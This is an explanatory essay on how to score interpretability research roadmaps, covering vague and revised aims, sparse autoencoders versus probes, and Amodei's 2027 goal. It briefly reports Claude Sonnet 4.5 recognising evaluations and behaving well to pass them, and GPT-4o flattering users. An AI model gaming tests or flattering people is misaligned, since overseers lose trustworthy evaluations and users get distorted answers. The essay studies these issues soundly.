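# Scoring Interpretability Research Roadmaps: Vague Aims, Changed Aims and Partial Credit

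## What interpretability roadmaps promise and what scoring one involves

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer the model's computation. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have published statements of how this work could make AI safer, and a few of them include dates. A roadmap is any published statement of what a research programme aims to achieve, with or without dates. Scoring a roadmap means judging later how much of it came true. Scoring is hard because many roadmaps include no measure of success, their authors sometimes reword them, and the results often come from settings much easier than the one the roadmap was about.

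### Basic concepts

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares training to growing a plant. Developers choose the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that emerges. A network's activations are the intermediate values it computes between input and output, and most interpretability work consists of reading or changing them.

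Early research on image networks found single neurons that responded to recognisable things, such as a wheel or a car. In language models, most neurons respond to many unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns. A feature is one such concept, which researchers treat as a pattern, or direction, across the neurons.

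A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling the overlapping patterns apart. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each set of activations x as a weighted sum of fixed directions,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

under a constraint that keeps nearly all the weights f at zero for any given input. Each direction d is a candidate feature, and people label it by looking at the inputs that switch it on. With this method Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei believes that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. The standard measures of an SAE are how closely the sum reproduces x and how few directions it needs. Neither shows that the features are the ones the model really uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, point out that nobody has a list of the true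 features to compare with.

A linear probe takes less compute to train than an SAE. A researcher collects examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell them apart. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples or known target, so it can find properties nobody thought to look for.

Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations to change what the model does. For example, when Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

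Researchers often test their methods on models where they can check the answer. A toy model is a small network that they build or train to study its workings completely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several companies and universities, gives the example of a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a problem in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

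### The documents

The loosest kind of roadmap is a list of reasons for doing the research. On March 11, 2022, Neel Nanda posted *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps by which research is supposed to reduce a risk. The post collects 19 arguments Nanda had heard for why mechanistic interpretability would reduce existential risk from AI, none with a date or a numerical target. Some describe a use for a tool, such as checking a trained model for misalignment before its release. Others concern institutions, such as the argument that companies might trust one another more if they could inspect one another's systems. One entry is the question of whether the field needs a theory of impact at all. Another is "microscope AI", the proposal to train a system on a complex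 task, work out how it does the task, and then do the task without deploying the system.

Nanda called the list's contents "pretty scattered and early stage thoughts", stressed that they were his opinion and not Anthropic's, and said that he had not thought hard about the categories, some of which overlapped. In a later review of the post, he said that he had written it in one to three hours. His main point had been that interpretability could help in many ways, and he thought that this still basically held. A small discussion group had rated the entries out of ten, putting "force-multiplier on alignment research" first and auditing a finished model third. Nanda asked readers not to take the ratings seriously or expect the participants to stand by them.

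In a comment beneath the list, the safety researcher Rohin Shah examined one entry, auditing. Suppose an audit finds that a model is dangerous and its developer holds it back. A less careful developer may then release something equally dangerous. For the audit to help by gaining time, Shah argued, people must have been uncertain about the risk, the tool must produce evidence that convinces most of them, and the extra time must change the outcome. A year later he added that he had understated the case for auditing, since a developer known to audit deeply might also give its rivals less reason to race. On either view, the benefit depends on more than a working audit tool. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, a longer essay published in August 2023, began as a critique of the list.

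*Impact stories for model internals*, a September 2023 list of 11 entries inspired by Nanda's, came closer to something a grader could use. Its author ran a workshop session in which researchers discussed what success in an entry would look like and how it might fail. The author also asks how much of the model people must explain for each application. A crude method is useful if it finds a dangerous capability, but showing that no such capability exists takes far more thorough work.

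Public goals set by a leader are shorter and firmer. Amodei's essay says that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. When the essay appeared in April 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reported this as a company goal. Company roadmaps are firmer still. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives goals target dates and includes a public log of what became of them.

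### Forecasts, aims and bets

Interpretability roadmaps contain forecasts, aims and bets, and each needs a different test. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, and the test is whether it was accurate. An aim is a result that someone undertakes to deliver, and the test is whether they delivered it. A bet is a commitment of time or money under uncertainty, and the test is whether it was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

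Amodei's essay includes a clear forecast alongside the 2027 aim. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability, on its current trajectory, becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, that is, between 2030 and 2035. This forecast could still come true even if Anthropic missed its 2027 aim. Sometimes a forecast is attached to the aim itself, as when Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" that it would achieve the interpretability parts of one roadmap goal. Failure on those parts would have counted fully against the aim but only slightly against the forecast.

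One aim that can already be scored is the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to pursue. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that even near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach. The team did not achieve this aim and has since turned to other work.

The same team spent much of 2024 on SAEs because they looked like a possible way to get an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made many other things easier. That seems a sound reason to start, but how the team carried out the work looks weaker, as it concedes. It tracked how well SAEs reconstructed activations when it could have tracked whether they helped with a concrete task, and after six months it had learned little about the question that motivated the work. Fair scoring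 has to separate the decision to start from the decision to continue without a better test.

Some would object to judging research bets by their stated path to impact at all. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can identify such a path in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The post grants that undirected work has sometimes been very fruitful, but its view is that researchers already do too much of it. The objection has force against scoring a bet by its outcome, but it does not excuse a wrong forecast.

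The same result can score well on one of these tests and badly on another. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Judged against the aim of helping to audit real models, this is a partial success, because the steering only partly suppressed the awareness. The result also counts against a forecast. The DeepMind team says it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier, but the best method used one contrasting pair of prompts and no SAE. That forecast deserves less weight than one written down beforehand, because the team reported it only after the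 result. Whether interpretability should get the credit is also open to dispute, since the DeepMind team classes the work as using a model's internals for control, without the understanding that would make it interpretability.

### What depends on the scores

Verdicts of this kind reach funders, research managers and the people who decide whether a model is safe to release. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, linked to Nanda's list in its February 2025 post on the technical safety research it wanted to fund, though a link is thin evidence of influence. The effect on staffing is easier to see. After SAEs performed worse in their tests than a method that needs less compute, Smith and colleagues scaled back their work on improving SAEs and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says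 the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time staff follow DeepMind's newer, task-driven approach.

Overly generous grades do the most harm in safety arguments. Amodei expects that tests resembling a "brain scan" will probably become a key part of how developers check their most capable models before release, and Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, already include evidence from interpretability. If graders count success on a planted flaw as success on a deployed system, a system card may overstate the assurance the method gives. The 80,000 Hours interview directly addresses this danger of over-reliance. An overly harsh grade can also do harm by leading people to abandon a tool that works for a narrower purpose.

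### The steps of scoring

Scoring involves five steps: establishing what was claimed, handling revisions, judging the setting the evidence comes from, adding up the credit and choosing the grader. The SAE test by Smith and colleagues is small enough to illustrate all five. Its task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team expected that a probe built from a few SAE features would pick up only the relevant concepts and would therefore perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe.

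Fixing the claim means writing down what would count as success before looking at the results. "SAEs are useful" is too vague to score. A scorable claim is specific enough that two informed graders would agree whether it came true, such as "An SAE probe beats a linear probe on kinds of request absent from its training data." The linear probe is the baseline, the simpler or less resource-intensive method that a new method must beat to show added value. The team itself would have accepted an SAE probe that only came close to the baseline, provided it worked in a distinctly different way. A grader has to choose between the strict standard and the more charitable one, and say which.

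Claims also change. Part of the original hope for SAEs was that they would recover a canonical set of true concepts inside the model. Smith and colleagues think current SAEs are far from doing this and doubt that such a set exists. They tested the more modest hope that SAEs would be useful in practice. This is a sensible change of research question, but it counts as a revision for scoring, and a good result on the newer question would not settle the older one.

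The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, a working chat model of moderate size, with 4,046 training examples. The 3,850 test examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that the probes had not seen. This is much closer to real use than a toy model, but it is still one task on one model, so the result cannot settle how well SAEs would find deception in a much larger system.

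The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, and further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. These results score zero on the strict claim. A grader who gives partial credit might give some for narrowing the gap, and some more because the SAEs exposed formatting quirks in the data that could have misled the probes. The team admits that cleaning up those quirks slightly favoured the linear probe and that simpler methods might have found them.

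The choice of grader affects every other step, because the grader picks the wording, the version and the weights. Smith and colleagues judged a technique in which they had invested heavily unfavorably, which makes their verdict more credible than praise would have been. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, also found that simple baselines could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. The two groups share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so the second verdict is only partly independent of the first.

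## Aims too vague to fail and how to make them testable

A grader can mark a claim wrong only if some result would have counted against it. Karl Popper used this test to separate scientific statements from other kinds in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934. He called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. A claim that something exists can't be refuted this way. One working perpetual motion machine would prove that such machines exist, but no failed search can prove that they don't, since there might be one where nobody has looked.

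"Interpretability could help to audit AI models" resembles the claim about the machine. It means roughly that some technique will be useful on some model at some time. Ten years of failure wouldn't refute it, because a useful technique might arrive in the eleventh. Most of the theories of impact in Nanda's 2022 list are similarly undated. Such a claim has some content, since a single success would confirm it, and it can be a good reason to start a project. But people who make it take no risk of being wrong, so a grader should give them less credit for a later success than they would give someone whose claim could have failed.

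A deadline removes part of the problem. "By the end of 2027, someone will have used interpretability to find a flaw in a released model" can fail, because after that date there is only a finite record to search. But a deadline is little use if readers cannot tell what would meet the aim. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* reports that its title is also the first of five "pillars" in a public benefit report that Anthropic released in October 2026. That wording does little harm as the heading of a long-term ambition, but nobody could score it, even with a date attached, because informed readers could disagree about which problems belong on the list and what it takes to solve one.

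### The parts of a scorable claim

The wording of a scorable claim has to settle seven things:

- The object, meaning the tool or method that has to succeed. "Interpretability" may or may not include a simple probe.
- The operation. Detecting that something is wrong with a model is easier than saying what is wrong, and repairing it is a further step.
- The threshold, such as a minimum share of cases and a maximum number of false alarms.
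- The range of cases. A tool may work on one small model and fail on the next.
- The baseline that the tool must beat.
- The date by which the result must exist.
- The judge who decides, and the evidence that the judge will see.

Few statements about interpretability cover all seven. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, covered several when he defined "very ambitious success" for mechanistic interpretability in a comment on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*. Researchers would split a model into parts and, for almost any part picked at random, be able to build an explanation that accounts for 90% of the optimisation that training put into it. Roughly, this means they could use such explanations to construct a system as good as one trained with 90% of the original computing power. Greenblatt expected the full explanation to be at least a thousandth as long as the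 model. For a model with a trillion weights, that comes to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

Picking the parts at random prevents researchers from presenting only the parts they understand, which Greenblatt thought was common. He also applied his standard to a well-known piece of work on curve detectors, which are neurons in an image network that respond to curved lines. The explanation recovered about 50% of the loss, a measure of how much of the network's performance it accounts for. Greenblatt estimated that this was probably well under 10% of the optimisation. Readers can use his definition to say how far a result falls short, but it is not a forecast because it includes no date and no judge.

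### Amodei's 2027 goal

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The quotation marks are his, perhaps because the phrase was shorthand for something longer. If Anthropic has a fuller definition, outsiders cannot grade by it until the company publishes it. In the same essay, he made a longer-range bet that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI". The table compares both statements with the seven parts.

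| Part | Goal for 2027 | Longer-range bet |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| Operation | Detect | Diagnose |
| Threshold | "Reliably", "most" | "Sophisticated and reliable" |
| Range of cases | "Model problems" | Problems in "even very advanced AI" |
| Baseline | None | None |
| Date | "By 2027" | Within 5 to 10 years |
| Judge | None | None |

"Reliably" could mean that the tool gives the same answer when testers repeat the test, that it rarely misses a problem of a kind it covers, or that it rarely raises a false alarm. A tool that flags every model as deceptive would have the first two properties, but its alarms would be useless because it would also flag every honest model. Amodei's description of a future "brain scan" is slightly more informative, since he says it should have "a high probability" of identifying a wide range of issues. This suggests that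 he cared mainly about misses, though he gives no figure.

"Most" ordinarily means more than half, but nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so a grader can't tell whether a tool has found most of them. The grader can instead test the tool on model organisms with planted flaws. The total is then known, but planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The score also depends on what the grader counts. If a model often invents references and very occasionally tries to deceive its developers, a tool that catches only the invented references finds most of the incidents, half of the kinds of problem and none of the serious ones.

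The same "brain scan" passage is the best guide to what Amodei means by "problems". He lists tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, flaws involving jailbreaks, the model's "cognitive strengths and weaknesses", "and much more". Cognitive strengths are not problems, so the list cannot serve as a definition. It also leaves unclear whether ordinary mistakes count. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei complains that nobody can say why a usually accurate model sometimes makes a mistake in summarising a financial document. On a charitable reading, the least demanding one that the wording fairly allows, the goal covers only the named safety problems. A strict reading includes errors of every kind, which makes the goal far harder to meet.

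"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Anthropic's goal is due by January 1, 2027 on the strict reading, about 20 months after the essay's publication, and by December 31 on the charitable one, about 32 months after. Amodei's reasons somewhat favour the strict date, because he feared that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027 and wanted interpretability to mature before them. But people often say "by" a year when they mean during it, so a fair grader would report a verdict for each date.

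Press coverage soon altered the claim. Gülen wrote that the goal was for Anthropic to reliably detect most AI model problems by 2027, omitting the word "interpretability". Under that version, problems that testers find by questioning the model also count, so Anthropic could succeed without any advance in interpretability. The article's headline, about wanting to "decode AI", suggests a much more ambitious goal than detection. An AiNews.com article, *Anthropic CEO*, included the words "We Must Understand AI Models Before 2027", which set the deadline before 2027 begins and replace detection with understanding. A grader relying on news reports could therefore judge Anthropic against a goal it never set.

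Unlike the goal, the longer-range bet is a forecast, and Amodei made it conditional on interpretability's "current trajectory". If the research changes direction, someone could argue that the bet is void, so Amodei should say in advance what would count as leaving that trajectory. The range of 5 to 10 years also allows a strict deadline of April 2030 and a charitable one of April 2035.

If Amodei thought a reliable diagnostic tool for very advanced AI was 5 to 10 years away, the goal for 2027 was presumably more modest, perhaps detecting problems in the models available then without fully diagnosing them. This supports a charitable reading of "most" and "problems", but the support is limited because companies sometimes set goals they do not expect to reach on time.

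In early December 2026, the goal was not yet due on either reading, though the strict deadline was about four weeks away. Later statements from Anthropic express a similar ambition in different words. One of the dated goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to obtain "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" from interpretability, which adds a baseline but lowers the threshold from most problems to some signal. In September 2026, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported Amodei's view that slower AI progress would help companies improve their interpretability. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei named "how well we can look inside" a model as one factor in whether its developers lose control of it. On December 3, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described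 a shift in the team's work towards research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Eighteen months from that date is June 2028, which is after even the charitable deadline. None of these statements gives a number of problems or says whether the 2027 goal still stands.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, testers assemble 20 known problems in a model and run an interpretability tool ten times on each. The tool finds 13 of the 20 at least once, but only 7 of those 13 in at least nine of the ten runs. Behavioural tests, which examine only the model's outputs and actions, also find 9 of the 13. The tool also raises 6 false alarms.

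| Reading of the goal | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more than half of the problems at least once | 13 of 20 (65%) | Pass |
| Finds more than half in at least nine of ten runs | 7 of 20 (35%) | Fail |
| Finds more than half, counting only those that behavioural tests missed | 4 of 20 (20%) | Fail |
| Finds at least 80% at least once | 13 of 20 (65%) | Fail |
| More than half of its alarms are correct | 13 of 19 (68%) | Pass |

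Anthropic could truthfully say that its tool had found most of the problems, and a critic could truthfully reply that it had reliably found only about a third. Both would accept every number in the table but disagree about what "reliably" means. The critic has the better case, because Amodei included the word, and it would add nothing if finding a problem at least once were enough. "At least once" is also a very easy standard. A tool with only a one-in-five chance of noticing a problem in any single run has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of noticing it at least once in ten runs.

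Counting only additional findings is harder to justify from the text, since Amodei set no baseline, but it fits his reasons for doing the research. In a footnote he compares finding deception through a model's behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, so a tool that found only what behavioural tests find would serve little purpose. But scoring the tool at 4 of 20 may be unfair, because it can add only problems that the behavioural tests missed. That number depends on how many of the remaining 7 problems the tests found, which is unspecified in the example. If they found none of them, they missed 11 problems, of which the tool found 4, or 36%. If they found all 7, they missed only 4 problems, and the tool found every one.

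Even the pass in the first row could be luck. Suppose the 20 problems are a random sample from a much larger set, and the tool can find exactly half of that set. It would still find 13 or more of the 20 about 13% of the time. A grader who wants to draw conclusions about model problems in general needs a larger sample.

The baseline can also change between the day someone sets a goal and the day it falls due. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that the team fears testers will be able to learn less from outputs alone. If behavioural tests found only 5 of the 13 problems next year, the tool's additional findings would double from 4 to 8 without any improvement in the tool. So for a goal to be scorable, whoever sets it has to specify whether the baseline is behavioural testing as it stands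 when the goal is set or when it falls due.

Rewriting the goal could settle most of these questions in advance. For example, the goal could be that by December 31, 2027, Anthropic's interpretability tools, used without behavioural tests, will identify at least 60% of 50 safety problems in its newest released model in nine of ten runs, with at most one false alarm for every four correct findings. Ten findings would have to be problems that the behavioural tests of that date missed, and a named outside evaluator would decide whether the goal was met. Anthropic might reasonably prefer other numbers, but any specific numbers would leave two graders with the same results little room to disagree.

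### How to measure vagueness

Researchers can measure how vague a claim is by giving several graders the same wording and the same results, and then counting how often their verdicts match. Since the results are identical, most of the disagreement must come from how the graders read the words. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, however, because two graders who tossed coins would also agree half of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

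κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two graders judge 100 invented sets of results for Amodei's goal, and each answers "met" in half of the cases. By chance, they would both say "met" in about 25 cases and both say "not met" in another 25, so pₑ is 0.5. If they agree in 70 cases, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

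The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If each grader answers "not met" in 90% of cases, they would agree by chance in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, barely higher than in the previous example. To test a rewritten goal, the same graders could judge the same 100 cases under the new wording. A rise in kappa from 0.4 to 0.9 would show that the rewrite had removed most of the ambiguity. It would not show that the goal had stayed the same, because an author can make a goal precise by replacing it with an easier one.

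Words for probability cause similar trouble because people interpret them differently. In 1951 Sherman Kent's office at the CIA warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility" that year. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but an official who read the report assumed they were much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. For *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), Andrew Mauboussin and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people to attach probabilities to 23 common words and phrases. Most answers for "a real possibility" also fell between about 20% and 80%.

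Amodei's phrase "bet strongly" has the same weakness. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the "MRI for AI" has not arrived by 2035, a forecaster who meant 70% scores 0.49 and one who meant 95% scores 0.90. Because Amodei gave no number, he could claim to have meant 70% if he turned out wrong and 95% if he turned out right.

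Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's review of his own essay, *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, shows one way to deal with this. He graded each claim with a symbol and published a key. A tick meant he was more than 90% confident he had been right, a lone question mark meant 30% to 70%, and a cross meant less than 10%. With the key, readers can see a mismatch between his wording and his confidence. He still thinks it "basically right" that people can usually do better without interpretability, yet he graded that claim with a lone question mark.

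### Is vagueness a fault?

Segerie's essay treats the lack of a workable path to impact as a defect in the research programme. He goes through several possible end points for interpretability and asks how each would make AI safer. One is "enumerative safety", the plan to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. Segerie argues that the task is badly specified, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Researchers could complete the list and still not know whether the model was dangerous. He is particularly critical of the work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and asks for a written plan of what their teams expect to achieve.

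The safety researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in a comment on the essay. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before people knew what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical use. Ngo thought interpretability was worth recommending simply because it is the best available route to a principled understanding of how deep learning works. He also thought that safety researchers spend too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcome they want and too little following up whatever gives them useful feedback. He granted that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

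Ngo's argument is a good defence of doing the research without a detailed plan, although his examples are all successes. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a similar list of fields that people once considered irrelevant, including neural networks and, before modern encryption, number theory. Neither author counts the obscure fields that stayed obscure, which a full assessment would need. The examples show that a field without a clear application can become useful, but not that interpretability probably will.

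The argument does not support the claim that interpretability will deliver a particular result, and if anything it counts against it. If nobody in Galileo's position could have named the uses of astronomy, nobody could have given them a date either. Amodei named a use and a year, so he needs evidence about the rate of progress towards that use. Some of his evidence is of this kind, such as the exercise in which teams used interpretability tools to help find a planted flaw. He also observes that researchers can now identify millions of concepts inside a model, which they could not do a year earlier, but this concerns understanding and is little evidence of how many problems they can detect.

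Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind took a position between the two in his reply to Segerie. He regards interpretability as a bet on creating new abilities that later alignment techniques can use, and he does not try hard to reason backwards from those uses to today's projects. But he favours testing interpretability on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at them. On this approach, the long-term purpose can stay vague, but each project could still produce a result that counts against it. The DeepMind team later adopted a similar policy, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists measuring progress by empirical feedback as one of its principles.

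*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, another reply to Segerie, lowers the burden of proof. Its author takes the blanket criticism to be that interpretability fails to make AI noticeably safer "in the vast majority of worlds", and argues that one concrete story of success with a "non-vanishing" probability is enough to answer it. In one such story, deception is a high-level behaviour and only a few behaviours of that kind are active at each word a model produces, so checking every word for deception could take little compute. The author does not consider any of the stories more than 50% likely.

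This reply does not refute the criticism it describes. If "the vast majority" means 90% of possible futures, a story with a 5% probability fits within the other 10%, and both sides can be right. The success stories would refute the criticism only if they covered more than 10% together, and the author gives no such estimate. The post supports its more modest conclusion that some fundamental interpretability research is worthwhile, but not a forecast of success, and its author says explicitly that the stories are not predictions.

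Potts, a strong supporter of the field, was more willing to say what would change his mind. He wrote in August 2025 that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. He would have felt convinced that it could work for safety if it had played a meaningful part when OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it through further training and changes to its instructions, without analysing its internal workings. Potts chose this test after the event, but it would be easy to restate for the next failure of the same kind.

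Critics' claims need to be testable too. Segerie wrote in 2023 that auditing deception with interpretability was "out of reach", without saying for how long or what an audit would have to find. In his review he called the phrase a little too strong and proposed saying instead that auditing deception without interpretability is currently much simpler, which is easier to check because it includes a baseline. He also wrote that he could not name a single mechanistic technique that does better than more classical methods at a practical goal on a non-toy task. One counterexample would refute the general claim that no such technique exists. He mentioned a possible one, a report from a group called Sieve that SAEs had steered a model better than other methods on a real-world task, but remarked that this "might still be a toy example". He may be right, but he did not define a toy task in a way that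 would let someone else decide.

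## Aims that change after the results arrive

Even a precisely worded aim is hard to score if its authors replace it before it falls due. A revision is any change to an aim's wording, scope, measure or date after publication. Researchers can revise an aim in five main ways:

- They can set a new date, which leaves the content alone and makes the delay easy to measure.
- They can narrow the scope, for example from explaining a whole model to explaining ten of its behaviours.
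- They can choose a new measure, such as success on a task where they used to count errors.
- They can give the same work a new purpose, such as controlling models where the purpose used to be understanding them.
- They can drop the aim.

When a team changes an aim after seeing results, a grader should keep the original wording and score it alongside the new version. Otherwise, a team could avoid ever recording a failure by dropping failing aims before they are graded. But a team that pursues an aim it no longer believes in, just to stay consistent, can waste years of work. So the grader also needs a way to tell whether a revision reflects something the team learned or is an attempt to save a failed claim.

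### Learning and rescue

The philosopher Imre Lakatos worked on this problem in the 1960s and 1970s. He pointed out that scientists rarely give up a theory once an observation contradicts it, as a simple reading of Popper says they should, and that they are often right not to. They usually keep their central ideas and change the surrounding assumptions until the theory fits again. Lakatos therefore judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if its changes only make the theory fit observations that contradicted it.

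Astronomy has an example of a revision that succeeded and one that failed. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way. Astronomers searched for this second planet, Vulcan, for decades and never found it, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without it. Both revisions were reasonable when he made them and both could have failed, and only later observations showed which one was right.

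Paul Feyerabend objected that this test has no time limit. A degenerating programme might recover later, so nobody can say when its supporters should give up. Lakatos accepted this, and thought people could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they did not deny its poor record. That does little to help a funder decide whether to stop paying, but it suits a grader, whose job is to record how the programme has done.

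### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how often researchers change their aims without saying so. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers should register the outcomes they plan to measure, such as deaths within a year, and name one or a few as primary. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes without telling the reader. A well-known case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The drug did no better than a placebo on any of the eight outcomes in the protocol. The researchers also examined at least 19 others, four of which favoured the drug, and in 2001 they published an article that presented it as effective.

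Switching is dangerous partly because of chance. If a drug does nothing, each outcome still has a 5% chance of passing the usual statistical test. The probability that at least one of k independent outcomes passes is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40% for 10 outcomes and 64% for 20. Researchers who can choose the outcome afterwards will often be able to report success with a useless drug.

Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford set up the COMPare project to measure the problem and correct it as it happened. Over six weeks in late 2015, they checked every trial published in five leading medical journals. They took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, from its entry in a public registry, and compared them with the published outcomes. They accepted changes that were declared in the article and wrote to the journal about undeclared ones.

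Their report, published in the journal *Trials* in 2019, covers 67 trials. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added 5.4 undeclared new outcomes. The team found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) that called for a letter to the journal. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

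The editors of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* disputed COMPare's method, arguing that registry entries and early protocols are often vague or out of date, and that a journal's own reviewers may have seen better versions. They added that planned outcomes are sometimes poor and that editors are right to ask authors to improve them. The first objection has some force, because COMPare found a public protocol that predated the trial in only 43% of cases. The second does not apply to COMPare, which allowed any change that the article declared. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare and explain such changes.

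Interpretability has no registry and no such guidelines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* comes closest, with a public log of amended and retired goals. For most other aims, a grader has to compare dated posts by hand.

### Olah's five hurdles

In July 2024 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research, published a short note called "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A year earlier, he wrote, he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. After it would have come scalability, meaning how to get from understanding the pieces of a large model to understanding the whole. A distant third would have been superposition in attention, the part of the network that moves information between words. Olah now saw "very significant progress" on superposition and named five hurdles that remained:

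- missing features, which current methods fail to find
- superposition spread across several layers
- superposition in attention
- interference weights, which are connections between features that exist only as a side effect of superposition
- "zooming out" from individual features to the whole model

Whether this changed the standard for success depends on what solving superposition had meant before. Anthropic's 2022 paper "Toy Models of Superposition" defined a solution as any method that lets researchers list all of a model's features. The list had to be complete because the researchers wanted to show that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and a list with gaps cannot show that. The paper anticipated Segerie's objection that a full list would not be enough, and called for researchers to also show that a model's features for deception play no part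 in particular computations. The explanation would also have to hold for all inputs, including unusual ones.

By this definition, superposition was far from solved in July 2024, and Olah himself supplied the evidence. In another note in the same update, he wrote that an SAE had found 13 million features in a Claude model (fewer than the 30 million that Amodei later cited). Some stood for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street corners there, and Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred of these. This suggested at least a hundred times as many features in total, so the SAE had found at most 1% of them. He warned that the rarest features, which he called the "dark matter" of neural networks, might never be found without a breakthrough.

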